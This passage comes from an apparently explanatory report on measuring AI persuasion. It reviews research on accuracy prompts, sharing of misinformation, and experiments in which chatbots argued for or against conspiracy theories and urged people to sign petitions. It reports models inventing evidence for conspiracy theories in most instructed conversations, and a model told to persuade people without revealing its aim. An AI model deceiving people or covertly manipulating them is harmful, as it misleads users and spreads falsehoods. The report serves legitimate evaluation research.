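### Reminding people about accuracy

Two experiments, with 727 and 780 participants in the main analysis, tested this prediction. People in the treatment group first rated the accuracy of one non-political headline, which the researchers presented as preparation for a different study. They then said how likely they would be to share each of 24 political headlines on Facebook. People in the control group went straight to the 24 headlines.

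Researchers call this kind of reminder an accuracy prompt. It contained no information about the 24 headlines, but it reduced people's willingness to share the false ones by 5.5 points in one experiment and 5.8 in the other, on a scale converted to run from 0 to 100. Willingness to share true headlines hardly changed. As a result, sharing discernment roughly doubled:

sharing discernment = rate of sharing true content − rate of sharing false content

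A third experiment found a similar effect among participants recruited to match the US population. Some of them rated how funny a headline was instead of how accurate it was, and this had no significant effect, so answering a question first was not enough by itself. In all three experiments, the prompt reduced sharing most for the headlines that other people had rated least plausible, as one would expect if participants were applying doubts they already had.

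This result matters to evaluators because the prompt changed what people were willing to share without giving them any reason to change their minds about the stories. But the researchers did not ask the prompted participants what they believed, and a reminder about accuracy may have made some of them more sceptical. The prompts also pushed people in a harmless direction. A message that drew attention away from accuracy, for instance by being very funny, could plausibly increase the sharing of false stories, but these experiments didn't test that.

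Pennycook and colleagues also fitted their model to two of the prompt experiments, using accuracy, politics and humour as the three qualities. Its predictions correlated with participants' answers at 0.86 and 0.80, and in the best fit, people cared about accuracy at least as much as about politics. The data fitted equally well with a variant in which people pay more attention to the quality they care about most. That variant put the chance that an unprompted participant was thinking about accuracy at 7% in one experiment and 61% in the other. Estimates that far apart are weak evidence of how inattentive people generally are. The difference between prompted and unprompted groups is much firmer evidence because it doesn't depend on the model.

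Another experiment estimated how much false sharing each of the three explanations accounts for. Half the participants rated the accuracy of every headline immediately before saying whether they would share it, which made them think about accuracy. The control group was asked only about sharing. For every 100 false headlines that people in the control group were willing to share, people who rated accuracy first were willing to share about 49. The researchers attributed the difference of about 51 to inattention. Of the remaining 49, people had rated about 33 as accurate, which the researchers attributed to confusion, and about 16 as inaccurate, which they attributed to preference.

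On these figures, only about a third of the willingness to share false headlines came with a considered belief that they were true. The estimate for inattention may be too high, because someone who has just told a researcher that a story is false may be embarrassed to say a moment later that they would share it. Pennycook and colleagues also thought of this analysis only after running the experiment, and they leave open what inattentive people believe at the time. Such people may have no view on whether a story is true, or they may assume it is true until something makes them think about it.

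### The Twitter experiment

All of these participants only said what they would share. To observe real sharing, the researchers found Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-leaning sites that professional fact-checkers rate as highly untrustworthy. Using accounts with innocuous names such as "CookingBot", they followed more than 136,000 of these users and selected 5,379 of those who followed back. They sent each one a private message, on a randomly chosen date, asking how accurate a single non-political headline was. They then compared the links that people posted in the 24 hours after the message with the links posted by people who had not yet received one.

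The researchers scored each link from 0 to 1, using fact-checkers' rating of the site. Before the message, the average score was 0.34, between Breitbart (0.16) and Fox News (0.39). The message raised it by 0.007, or about 2%. The estimate rises to 4.8% when counting only the days on which people would have posted a link after getting the message. Sharing discernment, here the number of links to mainstream sites minus the number to false or hyperpartisan ones, was 2.8 times as high after the message.

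The effect is small, but the message was brief and many people probably never read it. The analysis is a greater concern. The researchers had registered several plans in advance and later realised that none would give valid results, because people who posted nothing on a given day had no score. They therefore ran 192 reasonable analyses, of which 82% showed a significant improvement. This makes it unlikely that they picked one lucky result, but it is weaker evidence than a result from a single plan chosen in advance. The experiment also rated websites rather than individual stories, so a true report from Breitbart counted against the person who shared it.

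### How well the prompts have held up

Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Accuracy prompts are a replicable and generalizable approach for reducing the spread of misinformation*, pooled all 20 prompt experiments that their group had run between 2017 and 2020, including the unpublished ones. The experiments had 26,863 participants in total. On a scale from 0 to 100, average willingness to share was as follows:

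| | True headlines | False headlines | Sharing discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| No prompt | 39.6 | 34.1 | 39.6 − 34.1 = 5.5 |
| After a prompt | 40.4 | 30.9 | 40.4 − 30.9 = 9.5 |

Discernment rose by about 70%, but from a low baseline, and willingness to share false headlines fell by only about a tenth. The effect was larger among older, more reflective and more attentive participants. It was smaller in samples that resembled the general public than among workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks.

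Jahanbakhsh, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Lightweight Interventions at Posting Time*, prefer the ratio of false to true sharing. If someone shares 20% of the true stories they see and 10% of the false ones, and a prompt cuts these rates to 15% and 5%, discernment (the gap between the two rates) stays at 10 points. But if the person sees equal numbers of each, the proportion of false stories among those they share falls from a third to a quarter. Discernment can also miss an increase in false sharing, which is more serious for a test of persuasion. If a model made people more eager to share everything and the original rates rose to 40% and 30%, discernment would still be 10 points, although people would be sharing three times as many false stories. An evaluator who measured discernment would also need to report the rate of false sharing separately.

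The effect also appears outside the United States. In 2023, Arechar and colleagues tested prompts with COVID-19 headlines in 16 countries and found that the prompts broadly improved the accuracy of what people were willing to share. Several researchers worked on both that study and the *Nature* experiments, so it is not a fully independent check.

*Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (2020) found that a prompt nearly tripled discernment about COVID-19 news. An outside team, Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), repeated that experiment with newer headlines in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*. Their first 701 participants showed no significant effect. Following the rules of the replication programme, they recruited another 882, and the prompt had a significant effect in the combined sample. Discernment was 1.4 times as high with the prompt as without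 it, about half the improvement in the original. Testing the data twice raises the risk of a false positive, and Roozenbeek and colleagues did not correct for this. A separate statistical test gave only weak support for an effect. The prompt made people more willing to share true headlines in the original study, but less willing to share false ones in the replication.

A 2025 consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, describes the replication record as somewhat mixed. It cites research in which accuracy prompts had no effect on US conservatives or Spanish far-right voters, and suggests that they work less well when people find the false claims convincing. The attention model predicts this limit, because thinking about accuracy can't stop someone from sharing a falsehood they believe. Accuracy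 prompts probably have a small effect that varies with the audience. The size of that effect matters for whether platforms should use them, but not for whether belief and sharing can differ, because the original gap between people's answers about accuracy and their answers about sharing doesn't depend on how strong the prompts are.

Considering whether to share a claim can also affect how well people judge its accuracy. *The social media context interferes with truth discernment* (Epstein, Sirlin and colleagues, 2023) found in an experiment with 3,157 Americans that people were worse at telling true headlines from false ones when they were also considering whether to share them. According to MIT News, Epstein's explanation is that being asked about sharing puts people in a frame of mind that interferes with judging accuracy. *The limited effects of social media use on misperceptions* (2026)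 found no meaningful relation between how much Americans use social media and how well they distinguish true claims from false ones, so the experiment should not be taken to show that social media makes people generally worse at recognising the truth.

These order effects complicate adding a sharing question to a persuasion test. Participants who rate a claim's accuracy first will probably share fewer false claims than they otherwise would, while answering the sharing question first may make their accuracy ratings worse. The simplest solution, used in the 2019 experiment, is to put each question to a different random group. This requires about twice as many participants and can't show which individuals share claims they don't believe.

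### Habit, interest and the cost of attention

Other researchers accept that people share stories without believing them but give different reasons. *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased* (Ceylan, Anderson and Wood, 2023) attributes much of this sharing to habit. It argues that likes and comments reward people for posting things that attract attention, and that after enough repetition, seeing a post is enough to trigger a share. The paper reports that in one study, the 15% of participants with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 39% of the misinformation shared.

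If people share out of habit rather than inattention, a reminder about accuracy should have little effect on the most habitual sharers. Ceylan and colleagues tested this with 839 people. Half rated the accuracy of 16 headlines before deciding which to share, and the other half rated it afterwards. They concluded that thinking about accuracy did not deter habitual sharers.

The study's data don't support the conclusion that habitual sharers are immune to accuracy prompts. Clearer Thinking's *Report #12* (2025), from a project that checks published psychology research, re-examined the study. People who rated accuracy first were more discerning, and the analysis found no sign that this benefit was smaller for people with strong habits. Habitual sharers were less discerning with or without the accuracy task, but that doesn't show that the task helped them less. Clearer Thinking also found that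 one of the four questions about sharing habits mistakenly asked about reading news, and that the comparisons defined "weak habitual sharers" by a score below the scale's minimum. Ceylan and colleagues dispute how serious these errors are, and habit may still be important.

The Twitter experiment also counts against a strong version of the habit explanation. The message improved the quality of plain retweets, which take one click, but not of posts where people added their own words. If automatic behaviour resisted reminders, one would expect the opposite. A milder version, in which habit could be one reason accuracy doesn't come to mind, fits all the evidence so far. Rewards clearly matter, since discernment improved considerably in *Changing the incentive structure of social media platforms to halt the spread of misinformation* (six experiments, 951 people) when social rewards and punishments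 depended on whether a post was true.

Altay and colleagues offered another explanation in 2022, that people share some stories because they would be very interesting if true. Their participants rated false news as less accurate than true news but more interesting if true, and were more willing to share stories that scored highly on either rating. Someone who gives a report of a miracle cure a one-in-ten chance of being right may still think it worth sharing. In *No one is immune to misinformation*, subscribers to a fact-checking newsletter were asked why they had shared information they were unsure of. About 37% said that it seemed interesting, and 38% said they wanted a second opinion on whether it was true. People who share a story to get a second opinion spread it without having been persuaded that it is true.

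The attention model can easily include interest as another quality with its own weight, so interest and inattention are competing explanations only for stories that people have stopped to judge. If interest outweighs doubt, people should still share stories after calling them inaccurate. In the experiment that required people to judge every headline, such sharing accounted for about 16% of shares of false headlines, compared with 51% that disappeared once people thought about accuracy. So inattention seems to matter more for political headlines. This could differ for rumours about health or celebrities, where it is harder to be sure that a story is false. People may also share doubtful stories to please their political allies or protect their reputation, and these motives could account for some of the 16%.

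The newest explanation treats attention as something people choose. In *Endogenous Attention and the Spread of False News* (2026), Danenberg and Fudenberg assume that people like to share true and interesting stories but that checking them takes effort. For a story that is worth sharing at all, their assumptions imply that a person's attention will be:

attention = (q × θ × L) / (2c)

Here q is the chance that the story is false, θ is the chance that a false story would fool someone who wasn't paying attention, L is what the person loses overall by sharing a false story, and c is the effort of paying attention. If θ is 0.5, L is 2, c is 1, and one story in ten in the feed is false, attention is 0.05, so the person examines about one story in twenty. If six in ten are false, attention rises to 0.3.

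Making false stories less believable can help them spread, because people check less. Danenberg and Fudenberg suggest that a platform that fact-checks only a few stories might do better to check none, because labeling some stories would lead readers to trust the unlabeled ones more. This result is theoretical, and they offer no new data to support it.

None of the experiments described so far can show whether people choose how much attention to pay or whether the situation directs their attention, because prompts should work in either case. An experiment could separate the two by varying the proportion of false headlines that people see. If people choose how much attention to pay, they should become more careful as the proportion rises. In that case, the laboratory studies may underestimate everyday inattention, because half of their headlines were false and participants who noticed may have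 been more careful than they are on their own feeds.

### Whether people share what they say they would share

Most of this evidence measures sharing intentions, which are also survey answers. Mosleh, Pennycook and Rand (2020), in *Self-reported willingness to share political news articles in online surveys*, checked such answers against real behaviour. They took nearly 70 political headlines that 993 survey participants had assessed and counted how often each had been shared on Twitter. Headlines that more participants said they would share had also been shared more on Twitter, with a correlation of about 0.45. A headline that an extra 17 to 20% of participants said they would share had received about ten times as many shares.

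A correlation of 0.45 means that survey answers account for about a fifth of the variation in how widely the headlines spread, measured on a scale where each step is a tenfold increase. That is respectable, given that the participants and the Twitter users were different people and that chance and automated accounts also affect what spreads. But Mosleh and colleagues compared headlines rather than individuals, so they could not tell whether the people who said they would share a story were the ones who did. They also point out that changing people's intentions in a survey might not change their behaviour on Twitter. A persuasion test measures how much an encounter with a model changes people's answers, so it depends on those changes carrying over to behaviour.

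Unfried and Priebe (2024), in *Who shares fake news on social media?*, compared the same people's intentions and behaviour. They recruited 5,307 Facebook users in six African countries and showed them a false article claiming that a vaccine causes infertility. When asked, 52.1% said they would like to share it on Facebook, but when a share button then appeared, 13.8% clicked on it. The researchers deliberately made sharing tedious to limit the harm, so the true gap between intention and action is probably smaller.

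If everyone exaggerated by the same factor, researchers could still compare models, but Unfried and Priebe found that the characteristics that predicted intentions differed from those that predicted clicks. For example, people with weaker numerical skills were more likely to say they would share the article but no more likely to click. A model that mainly influenced such people could appear to have a large effect on sharing when it had almost none. Sharing intentions are useful for identifying which content is likely to spread, but much less reliable for predicting how many people will share it, or who.

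### How strongly belief still predicts sharing

In the same experiment, participants who believed the article were about twice as likely to share it as those who doubted it. Later in the survey, participants rated how true the article was, and 54.7% scored it at or below the midpoint of the scale, which Unfried and Priebe counted as recognising that it was false. This group made 37% of the clicks on the share button, which means that about 9% of the doubters shared the article, compared with about 19% of those who believed it. The rate among people who actively disbelieved it may be lower than 9%, because the doubters include everyone who chose the midpoint.

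Other researchers have found the same tendency with different methods. *Why do people spread false information online?* (2020) found that believing a story was true was the strongest predictor of how likely people said they were to share it. Danenberg and Fudenberg cite a 2023 analysis by Chen, Pennycook and Rand in which perceived accuracy affected sharing more than how evocative or familiar a story was. In *Hedging, ambiguity, and the rejection of misinformation* (2026), Chinese readers were more willing to share a debunked claim when they had misjudged it as true, though being asked to judge each claim first may have led them to give accuracy more weight than usual.

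Premise 3 therefore holds for sharing only in its weak form. A model that convinces people of a false claim will probably also get more of them to spread it, so belief change is a useful warning sign. But it is incomplete, because a model could also increase sharing by making a claim funnier, more interesting or more useful to one political side, and many of the people who shared it would still call it false if asked.

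## What people would post after an AI has argued with them

In the headline experiments, people reacted to stories that nobody had argued them into believing, whereas in a persuasion evaluation, a model has just spent several minutes making a case. Costello and colleagues measured how such conversations change belief in four studies with 3,996 Americans, comparing AI arguments for and against conspiracy theories. In the last study, they also measured what people would post afterwards. An evaluator who saw only the belief ratings would have misjudged how much the conversations changed what people were willing to spread.

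### Arguing for and against a conspiracy theory

Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, such as the idea that the government controls people's behaviour with aircraft trails. They rated from 0 to 100 how confident they were that a one-sentence summary of the theory was true, and only people who answered between 25 and 75 continued. The researchers randomly instructed a model to argue for or against the theory. Participants chatted with the model, then rated the same sentence again. An automated fact-check classed 91% of the theories as false and 2% as true, so arguing for a theory nearly always meant promoting a falsehood.

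The participants were all undecided, so the studies can't show how such a model affects committed believers, who may be the most likely to post.

In Study 1, 1,092 people talked with a version of GPT-4o whose safeguards the researchers had removed. Belief in a theory rose by an average of 13.6 points when the model argued for it and fell by 12.1 when the model argued against it, a difference in size small enough to be due to chance. But belief moved by 40 points or more in 16% of the people who heard arguments against their theory, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments for it. Arguing for a theory made many people somewhat more inclined to believe it, while arguing against it led a smaller number to abandon it almost entirely.

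Study 2 repeated the experiment on 814 people with the ordinary GPT-4o available to the public. The results were much the same, with belief rising by 11.9 points or falling by 12.9, depending on which side the model argued. OpenAI's safeguards made little difference because the model still argued for the conspiracy theory in 97% of the conversations where the researchers told it to.

### A truth instruction and a correction

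In the first two studies, the instructions allowed the model to invent evidence. In Study 3, with 818 people, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. Arguing against a conspiracy theory still worked about as well as before, lowering belief by 11 points, but arguing for one raised belief by only 4.6 points. The share of false claims in the model's arguments for conspiracy theories fell from 22.8% to 5.9%.

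The instruction worked in two ways. In about 15% of the conversations, the model failed to make the case it had been given, and often ended up arguing against the theory as it set out the facts. These conversations lowered belief by 14.4 points. When the model did argue for the theory, it had about 64% of the effect it had in Study 2.

That remaining effect suggests that counting false statements is not enough to measure manipulation. A model can mislead with true statements, for instance by describing real government secrets and leaving the listener to infer that another exists. Even in the first two studies, the most accurate quarter of conversations raised belief by about 11 points.

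Everyone who had heard arguments for a theory then received a correction. The researchers told them that the AI might have used false information, and a second GPT-4o with the full transcript rebutted the false claims one by one. This lowered belief by 19.2 points in Study 1, to 5.8 points below where people had started, and by 15.4 points in Study 2, to 3.2 points below. But the correction came within minutes and addressed exactly what each person had heard, and someone misled by a chatbot at home is unlikely to get anything like it.

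### Scoring what people would post

Study 4 had 1,272 participants and used four of the most advanced models available at the time: Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and xAI's Grok 4. The models had their normal safeguards, but the instructions again allowed them to invent evidence.

It would have been unethical to get people to spread conspiracy theories online, so the researchers used mock posts. Before the conversation, participants wrote a public post about their theory as they naturally would, and rated from 0 to 100 how likely they would be to share it. After the conversation, they rated their belief again, then wrote and rated a second post. These ratings measure intentions to share, and as in the headline studies, it is uncertain how closely they match real sharing.

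The researchers had five language models from different developers score each post's stance from 0 (against the theory) to 100 (for it), and used the middle score. They did not give the models information about which conversation the writer had had. One researcher also scored 150 posts by hand and, for 87% of them, agreed with the models about which side the post took.

The main measure combines stance with the likelihood of sharing:

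weighted score = (stance − 50) × (likelihood of sharing ÷ 100)

The score ranges from −50 for a post that attacks the theory to +50 for one that supports it, if the writer would certainly share the post. A post the writer would not share scores 0, whatever its content.

A hypothetical woman is unsure whether NASA faked the moon landings. In her first post, she asks why the flag seems to wave. The table shows her score before the conversation and two scores she might have afterwards.

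| | Stance | Likelihood of sharing | Weighted score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the conversation | 70 | 40 | 20 × 0.4 = 8 |
| After a model argues against the theory | 20 | 60 | −30 × 0.6 = −18 |
| After a model argues for the theory | 90 | 20 | 40 × 0.2 = 8 |

Her score moves by 26 points when the AI argues against the theory. When it argues for the theory, her post becomes far more one-sided but she is half as willing to share it, so her score stays at 8, even if she believes the theory much more than before.

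Very different people can get the same weighted score. A neutral post that someone will certainly share scores zero, as does a fierce post that they will never share. Costello and colleagues also reported a count that is easier to interpret. A person "would post for the theory" if their post supports the theory and they rate their likelihood of sharing it above 50, and "would post against it" if their post opposes the theory and the rating is above 50.

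### What changed

After models argued against the theories, the share of people who would post for their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, and the share who would post against it rose by 22.2 points. Arguing for the theories had a much smaller effect on posting:

| Model told to argue for the theory | Conversations in which it did so | Change in belief | Change in share who would post for the theory |
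|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | +23.2 points | +8.8 percentage points |
| Grok 4 | 94% | +20.9 points | +8.5 percentage points |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | +16.1 points | +4.1 percentage points |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | −14.0 points | −20.8 percentage points |

None of the three increases in posting was statistically significant by the usual standard, although Claude's and Grok's came close. These results don't rule out an effect. Only about 160 people heard each model argue for a theory, so a real effect could have missed significance, and two near misses of almost the same size and in the same direction are better evidence together than either is alone. An increase of eight or nine would-be posters per hundred conversations would matter to someone running a million conversations, because it would add 80,000 to 90,000 would-be posters.

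Among the three models that mostly followed their instructions, arguing for a conspiracy theory raised belief in it by an average of 20.1 points, and arguing against one lowered belief by 20.3. Judged by belief alone, these models were about equally good at promoting conspiracy theories and debunking them. But arguing for a theory raised would-be posting in support of it by about 7 percentage points, while arguing against one reduced such posting by about 24.

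Dividing the change in posting by the change in belief gives rough conversion rates. Each point of belief gained added about 0.35 percentage points of posting for the theory (7.1 ÷ 20.1), and each point lost reduced posting by about 1.2 (23.9 ÷ 20.3). Applying the debunking rate to the conspiracy-promoting models would have predicted about 24 new posters per hundred conversations, more than three times the actual number. Applying the promotion rate to debunking would have predicted only about 7 fewer. In this experiment, judging by belief change alone would have overstated how far people would spread falsehoods and understated how much good the debunking did.

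Claude raised belief most, followed by Grok, Gemini and GPT-5.2, and the models ranked in the same order for posting. This supports O'Keefe's finding that different outcomes usually rank messages alike, but only modestly, since there were four models and three of them were close together. A developer could have used the belief ratings to identify which of these models most needed better safeguards, but not to estimate how much false content a model would put into circulation.

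### Threefold or 28-fold

Costello and colleagues report that, in conversations where the model did as instructed, arguing against the theories had about three times as large an effect on posting as arguing for them. Across all conversations, the effect was 28 times as large.

GPT-5.2 accounts for most of the difference. When instructed to promote a conspiracy theory, it argued against the theory in 62.5% of conversations and refused in another 15.6%. 3.6% of its claims were false, compared with 40.7% for Claude, 82.1% for Grok and 88.6% for Gemini. People assigned to hear GPT-5.2 promote their theory posted in support of it much less, almost as if they had been assigned to the other group.

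On the simple count, Claude, Grok and Gemini raised posting for the theories by 8.8, 8.5 and 4.1 points, an average of 7.1. Debunking raised posting against the theories by 22.2 points, about three times as much. Including GPT-5.2's fall of 20.8 points brings the average for promotion down to about 0.1, because its debunking cancels out the other three models' promotion. Dividing 22.2 by a number so close to zero gives a ratio above 100, so the reported ratio of 28 presumably comes from the weighted score.

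The threefold figure measures how people react to a model that does argue for a falsehood, which is what matters for efficacy. The 28-fold figure combines people's reactions with how often the models comply, and it depends on which models the researchers happened to include. It would have been far smaller without GPT-5.2, and someone who wants to spread a conspiracy theory would choose one of the other three models.

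### Why posting might respond more to debunking

The researchers suggest that people are more cautious about what they say publicly than about what they privately believe, partly because sharing falsehoods can harm their reputation. Their results fit this explanation, but they also fit others.

One possible explanation is that, as in Study 1, arguing against a theory produced more very large changes in belief than arguing for it. If people rewrite a post only after changing their minds completely, a few large changes will affect posting more than many small ones, even when the average change is the same. The asymmetry in posting would then still come from belief, and an evaluator might have predicted some of it from the full spread of belief changes instead of the average.

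Starting positions may also have contributed. The share of participants in the debunking group willing to post for their theory fell by 23.9 percentage points, so at least 23.9% must have been willing to do so at the start. Posts against the theories rose by nearly as much as posts for them fell, which suggests that people who were going to post anyway switched sides. Promoting a theory can't do much to change the posts of people who already favour it publicly, so it has to persuade others to start posting, which is probably harder.

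A more serious problem is that Study 4 had no control group that wrote two posts without a persuasive conversation in between. Costello and colleagues left one out because earlier experiments had found almost no change in belief among people who talked with an AI about something unrelated. But people's posts could change even if their beliefs didn't. Just before writing the second post, participants re-rated how true their theory was, and the accuracy prompts showed that a question like this can make people less willing to share falsehoods.

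If writing a second post would by itself have reduced posting for the theories by 8.4 percentage points, the true effect of promotion would be 7.1 + 8.4 = 15.5 points and the true effect of debunking would be 23.9 − 8.4 = 15.5 points, so there would be no asymmetry. A drop that large seems unlikely, since the accuracy prompts lowered willingness to share false headlines by only about three points on average, though on a different scale. A smaller drop could still explain part of the gap. Adding a control group would measure the drop, but would require a few hundred more participants.

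### The expression of concern about the 2024 paper

The assumption about control groups comes partly from the same team's best-known work. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024), 2,190 people who believed a conspiracy theory talked with GPT-4 Turbo, which argued against it. Their belief fell by about 20%, and the effect lasted at least two months.

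In June 2026, *Science* attached an editorial expression of concern to the paper. Phelan writes in *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article* that the paper's rules for excluding participants did not match those in the published analysis code, and that the public dataset contained extra rows added by a coding error. The researchers reported the problems to the journal and supplied a corrected analysis. They say its results match the originals in direction, statistical significance and size. *Science* began evaluating the corrected results.

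An expression of concern warns readers about a paper without withdrawing it. Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories* quotes Costello as saying that none of the findings or conclusions will change. It also reports that Brendan Nyhan, the political scientist behind the Trump fact-checking experiments, and his students have reproduced the result in two independent experiments.

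*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) reports two further experiments by the team, with 2,193 people. The second included a control group that chatted about firefighters, American healthcare or the merits of cats and dogs. The debunking effect persisted even when the researchers told people that the AI would try to change their minds, halved the length of its replies, or replaced the conversation with a single tailored message. It weakened substantially only when they forbade the model to use facts and evidence.

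*Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) also used control groups. Its studies took place in the days after the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 killing of the activist Charlie Kirk. Compared with an irrelevant chat, debunking lowered belief by about 7 points in each case, although little was yet known about either attacker. In the Kirk study, it did not change support for political violence, which was already low (about 12 out of 100).

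It therefore seems very likely that AI conversations can reduce belief in conspiracy theories, whatever *Science* decides about the original dataset. The evidence about posting comes only from Study 4. The expression of concern doesn't affect that study, but nobody has yet repeated it with a control group.

### Whether posting moved without belief

If people change what they would share without changing what they believe, a belief rating will miss it. Costello and colleagues found that changes in belief and changes in the weighted posting score were only moderately correlated, at .41 among people who heard arguments for their theory and .34 among those who heard arguments against it. Belief change therefore accounts for only about 17% and 12% of the variation in how much the posting score changed.

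Those proportions probably understate the connection between belief and posting. Each measure relied on a single rating or a single post before and after, and the difference between two noisy measurements is noisier than either one. Even if posting followed belief perfectly, the correlation would be well below 1. The figures suggest that belief matters, but other influences could also matter a lot.

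The second piece of evidence, which seems more direct, comes from participants whose belief had not moved towards the side their model was assigned to argue. Among them, debunking affected posting 9.7 points more than promotion did. The researchers conclude that debunking reduced people's intention to share conspiracy theories even when it didn't reduce their belief.

The researchers selected these people by something that happened after the conversation, so random assignment no longer makes the two groups alike. Those who resist a debunking may be unusually attached to their theory, while those who resist promotion of a theory may be unusually sceptical. That difference alone might make their posts change differently.

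People whose belief "did not move towards" the assigned side include those whose belief moved the other way. If the analysis kept everyone, as the main results do, the supposedly unmoved people in the promotion group include many whom GPT-5.2 had talked out of their theory, and they would naturally post against it. The 9.7-point gap might then partly reflect changes in belief, which the analysis was meant to exclude.

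Costello and colleagues were more cautious about a related method in their study of the Trump and Kirk conspiracies, and the same caution applies here. They used participants' immediate change in belief to predict what participants believed weeks later, but called the result merely suggestive because something else might have influenced both.

A better test compares whole randomised groups on both outcomes. Jaidka, Mujtahid and colleagues (2026) did this in *Chatbot Engagement Does Not Always Beget Metalearning*, with about 2,200 people in the United States, India and Singapore. Participants saw genuine photographs with false captions, then got links to sources, a written fact-check, a conversation with a fact-checking chatbot, or no correction. All three corrections reduced people's willingness to share the false claims by 0.11 to 0.12 standard deviations. Only the chatbot significantly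 improved their ability to tell true claims from false ones, by about 0.10.

The links and the written fact-check may have changed belief as well as sharing, because the measure of accuracy combined answers about true and false claims. If a correction made people doubt everything, they would believe both the true and the false claims less, and their overall accuracy might not change. Before answering, the corrected participants had also learned that they had seen many true and false items, which could work like an accuracy prompt. The effect on sharing was not significant in the United States, where the study took place just before the 2024 election.

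### Sharing what an AI wrote

Research on AI-written content has also found that people can be equally willing to share statements they believe to different degrees. Bashardoust, Feuerriegel and Shrestha (2024), in *Comparing the willingness to share for human-generated vs. AI-generated fake news*, showed 988 Americans 20 false statements about COVID-19. People had written half of them and GPT-4 the other half, but the participants didn't know this. On average, they judged 49.6% of the human statements accurate but only 36.3% of GPT-4's, yet they were equally willing to share the two kinds, at 11.6% and 11.9%.

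An evaluator who measured only belief would have called GPT-4 the weaker source of misinformation, even though it was just as effective when measured by willingness to share. The correlation between judging a statement accurate and being willing to share it was only .16, partly because most people refused to share almost anything.

The experiment is weaker evidence of how well AI writes. The human statements came mostly from fact-checking websites, which tend to examine claims that have already spread. GPT-4's came from a one-line request for an incorrect statement about COVID-19, with no attempt to make it convincing.

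In *Beliefs and sharing intentions of human- and AI-generated fake news*, Stefkovics and Gere (2026) made a fairer comparison by having GPT-4o write its own versions of existing news items about the war in Ukraine. About 27,000 people in 27 European countries each rated eight items. Whether a human or the AI wrote an item made little difference to both belief and willingness to share. Participants thought 47% of the AI versions and 44% of the human ones were mostly or completely real, and they were willing to share 31% and 29%, respectively.

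Whether the item was true mattered more, but it affected belief more than sharing. People rated 57% of true items and 34% of false ones as real, a gap of 23 percentage points. They were willing to share 34% of the true items and 26% of the false ones, a gap of only 8 points. Pennycook and colleagues found a stronger version of this pattern among Americans in 2019. The European participants answered the belief question immediately before the sharing question, which may have made them more careful about what they shared.

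Labels can also reduce belief more than sharing. Wittenberg, Epstein and colleagues (2025), in *Labeling AI-generated media online*, showed 7,579 Americans misleading AI-generated images, some of which carried a warning. In the first of two experiments, a label stating that AI had generated the image lowered belief in the accompanying claim by 0.14 standard deviations, but willingness to share it by only 0.04. Labels describing the content as manipulated or false reduced both. In the second experiment, the "AI-generated" label again had no significant effect on sharing. The margins of error are wide enough that the label might have reduced sharing as much as belief, but a platform that measured only belief could easily overestimate the label's effect on sharing.

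Labeling a written political argument as AI-generated may not alter its effect on readers' beliefs. Gallegos, Shani and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects*, where AI-written messages about four public policies moved the views of 1,601 Americans by 9.7 points on average. Telling readers that an AI or a human expert had written the message made no significant difference to their attitudes or their willingness to share it. The researchers had corrected factual errors in the messages and chosen policies that few people felt strongly about.

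The clearest case of people changing what they share but not what they believe involves repetition. Influence campaigns often post one message word for word from many accounts, and an AI can now paraphrase it so that the posts look independent. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* (Dash, Xu and colleagues, 2025) randomly assigned 1,200 people to see copied posts, AI paraphrases or unrelated posts. The campaign messages came from two real campaigns, one about the 2020 US election and one about COVID-19.

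Overall, neither tactic significantly changed belief in the false claims, although the paraphrases made people think that more of the public agreed with the claims. The copied posts made people less willing to share the message than the control group, while the paraphrases did not. Dash and colleagues had expected identical posts to look more like an attempt at persuasion, but participants did not see them that way. The direct difference in sharing between copies and paraphrases fell just short of statistical significance. If that difference is real, AI helps such a campaign mainly by avoiding the reluctance to share that copied posts cause, an advantage that an average belief rating would not detect.

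## Getting people to act, including those who already agree

Whether people post about a conspiracy theory depends partly on whether they believe it. Other actions that worry evaluators require much less convincing. Someone who wants a million signatures or a crowd outside a parliament can often find enough people who already agree, and the difficulty is getting them to act.

Political scientists use the term mobilisation for getting people to act on a view, including people who already held it. Persuasion changes the view itself. Election campaigns do both, by trying to win over undecided voters and by reminding known supporters to vote. If a party has 1,000 supporters in a town and a reminder raises their turnout from 60% to 65%, the party gains 50 votes, but surveys of the town's opinions before and after the reminder would show no change.

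During the 2010 US congressional elections, Robert Bond and colleagues tested a reminder of this kind on 61 million Facebook users. They found that the message, which encouraged people to vote but gave them no reason to prefer one candidate to another, raised actual turnout. Jones, Bond and colleagues repeated the experiment during the 2012 presidential election and again found a significant increase in voting (*Social influence and political mobilization*, 2017). Such messages usually have smaller effects in major elections, when many campaigns are already urging people to vote.

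A Facebook banner delivers the same few words to everyone. A chatbot can ask what someone cares about, answer their excuses and keep asking.

### The petition experiments

The best evidence on whether chatbots can mobilise people comes from the two petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, which collected 17,950 responses from 14,779 UK adults in September 2025 and March 2026. The researchers randomly assigned each participant one of eight real petitions run by established organisations, on topics including nuclear disarmament, electoral reform, child poverty and the treatment of pigs on farms. Participants rated their support for the petition and the organisation on seven-point scales before and after talking with a model for about seven minutes.

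The model had instructions to persuade the participant to sign without revealing that it was trying to. About a fifth of participants formed a control group and talked with an AI about a neutral subject, such as recycling or antibiotics.

After the conversation, everyone could say whether they wanted to sign. Those who said yes could go on to a signing page, where they had to enter their first and last name and email address, agree to receive emails from the organisation, and click "Sign this petition". The researchers counted only those who completed every step, and the signatures went to the real petition. A participant could still have typed a false name, but completing these steps is much closer to an ordinary political act than ticking a box in a survey.

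The table shows how much more people did after a persuasive conversation than after a neutral one.

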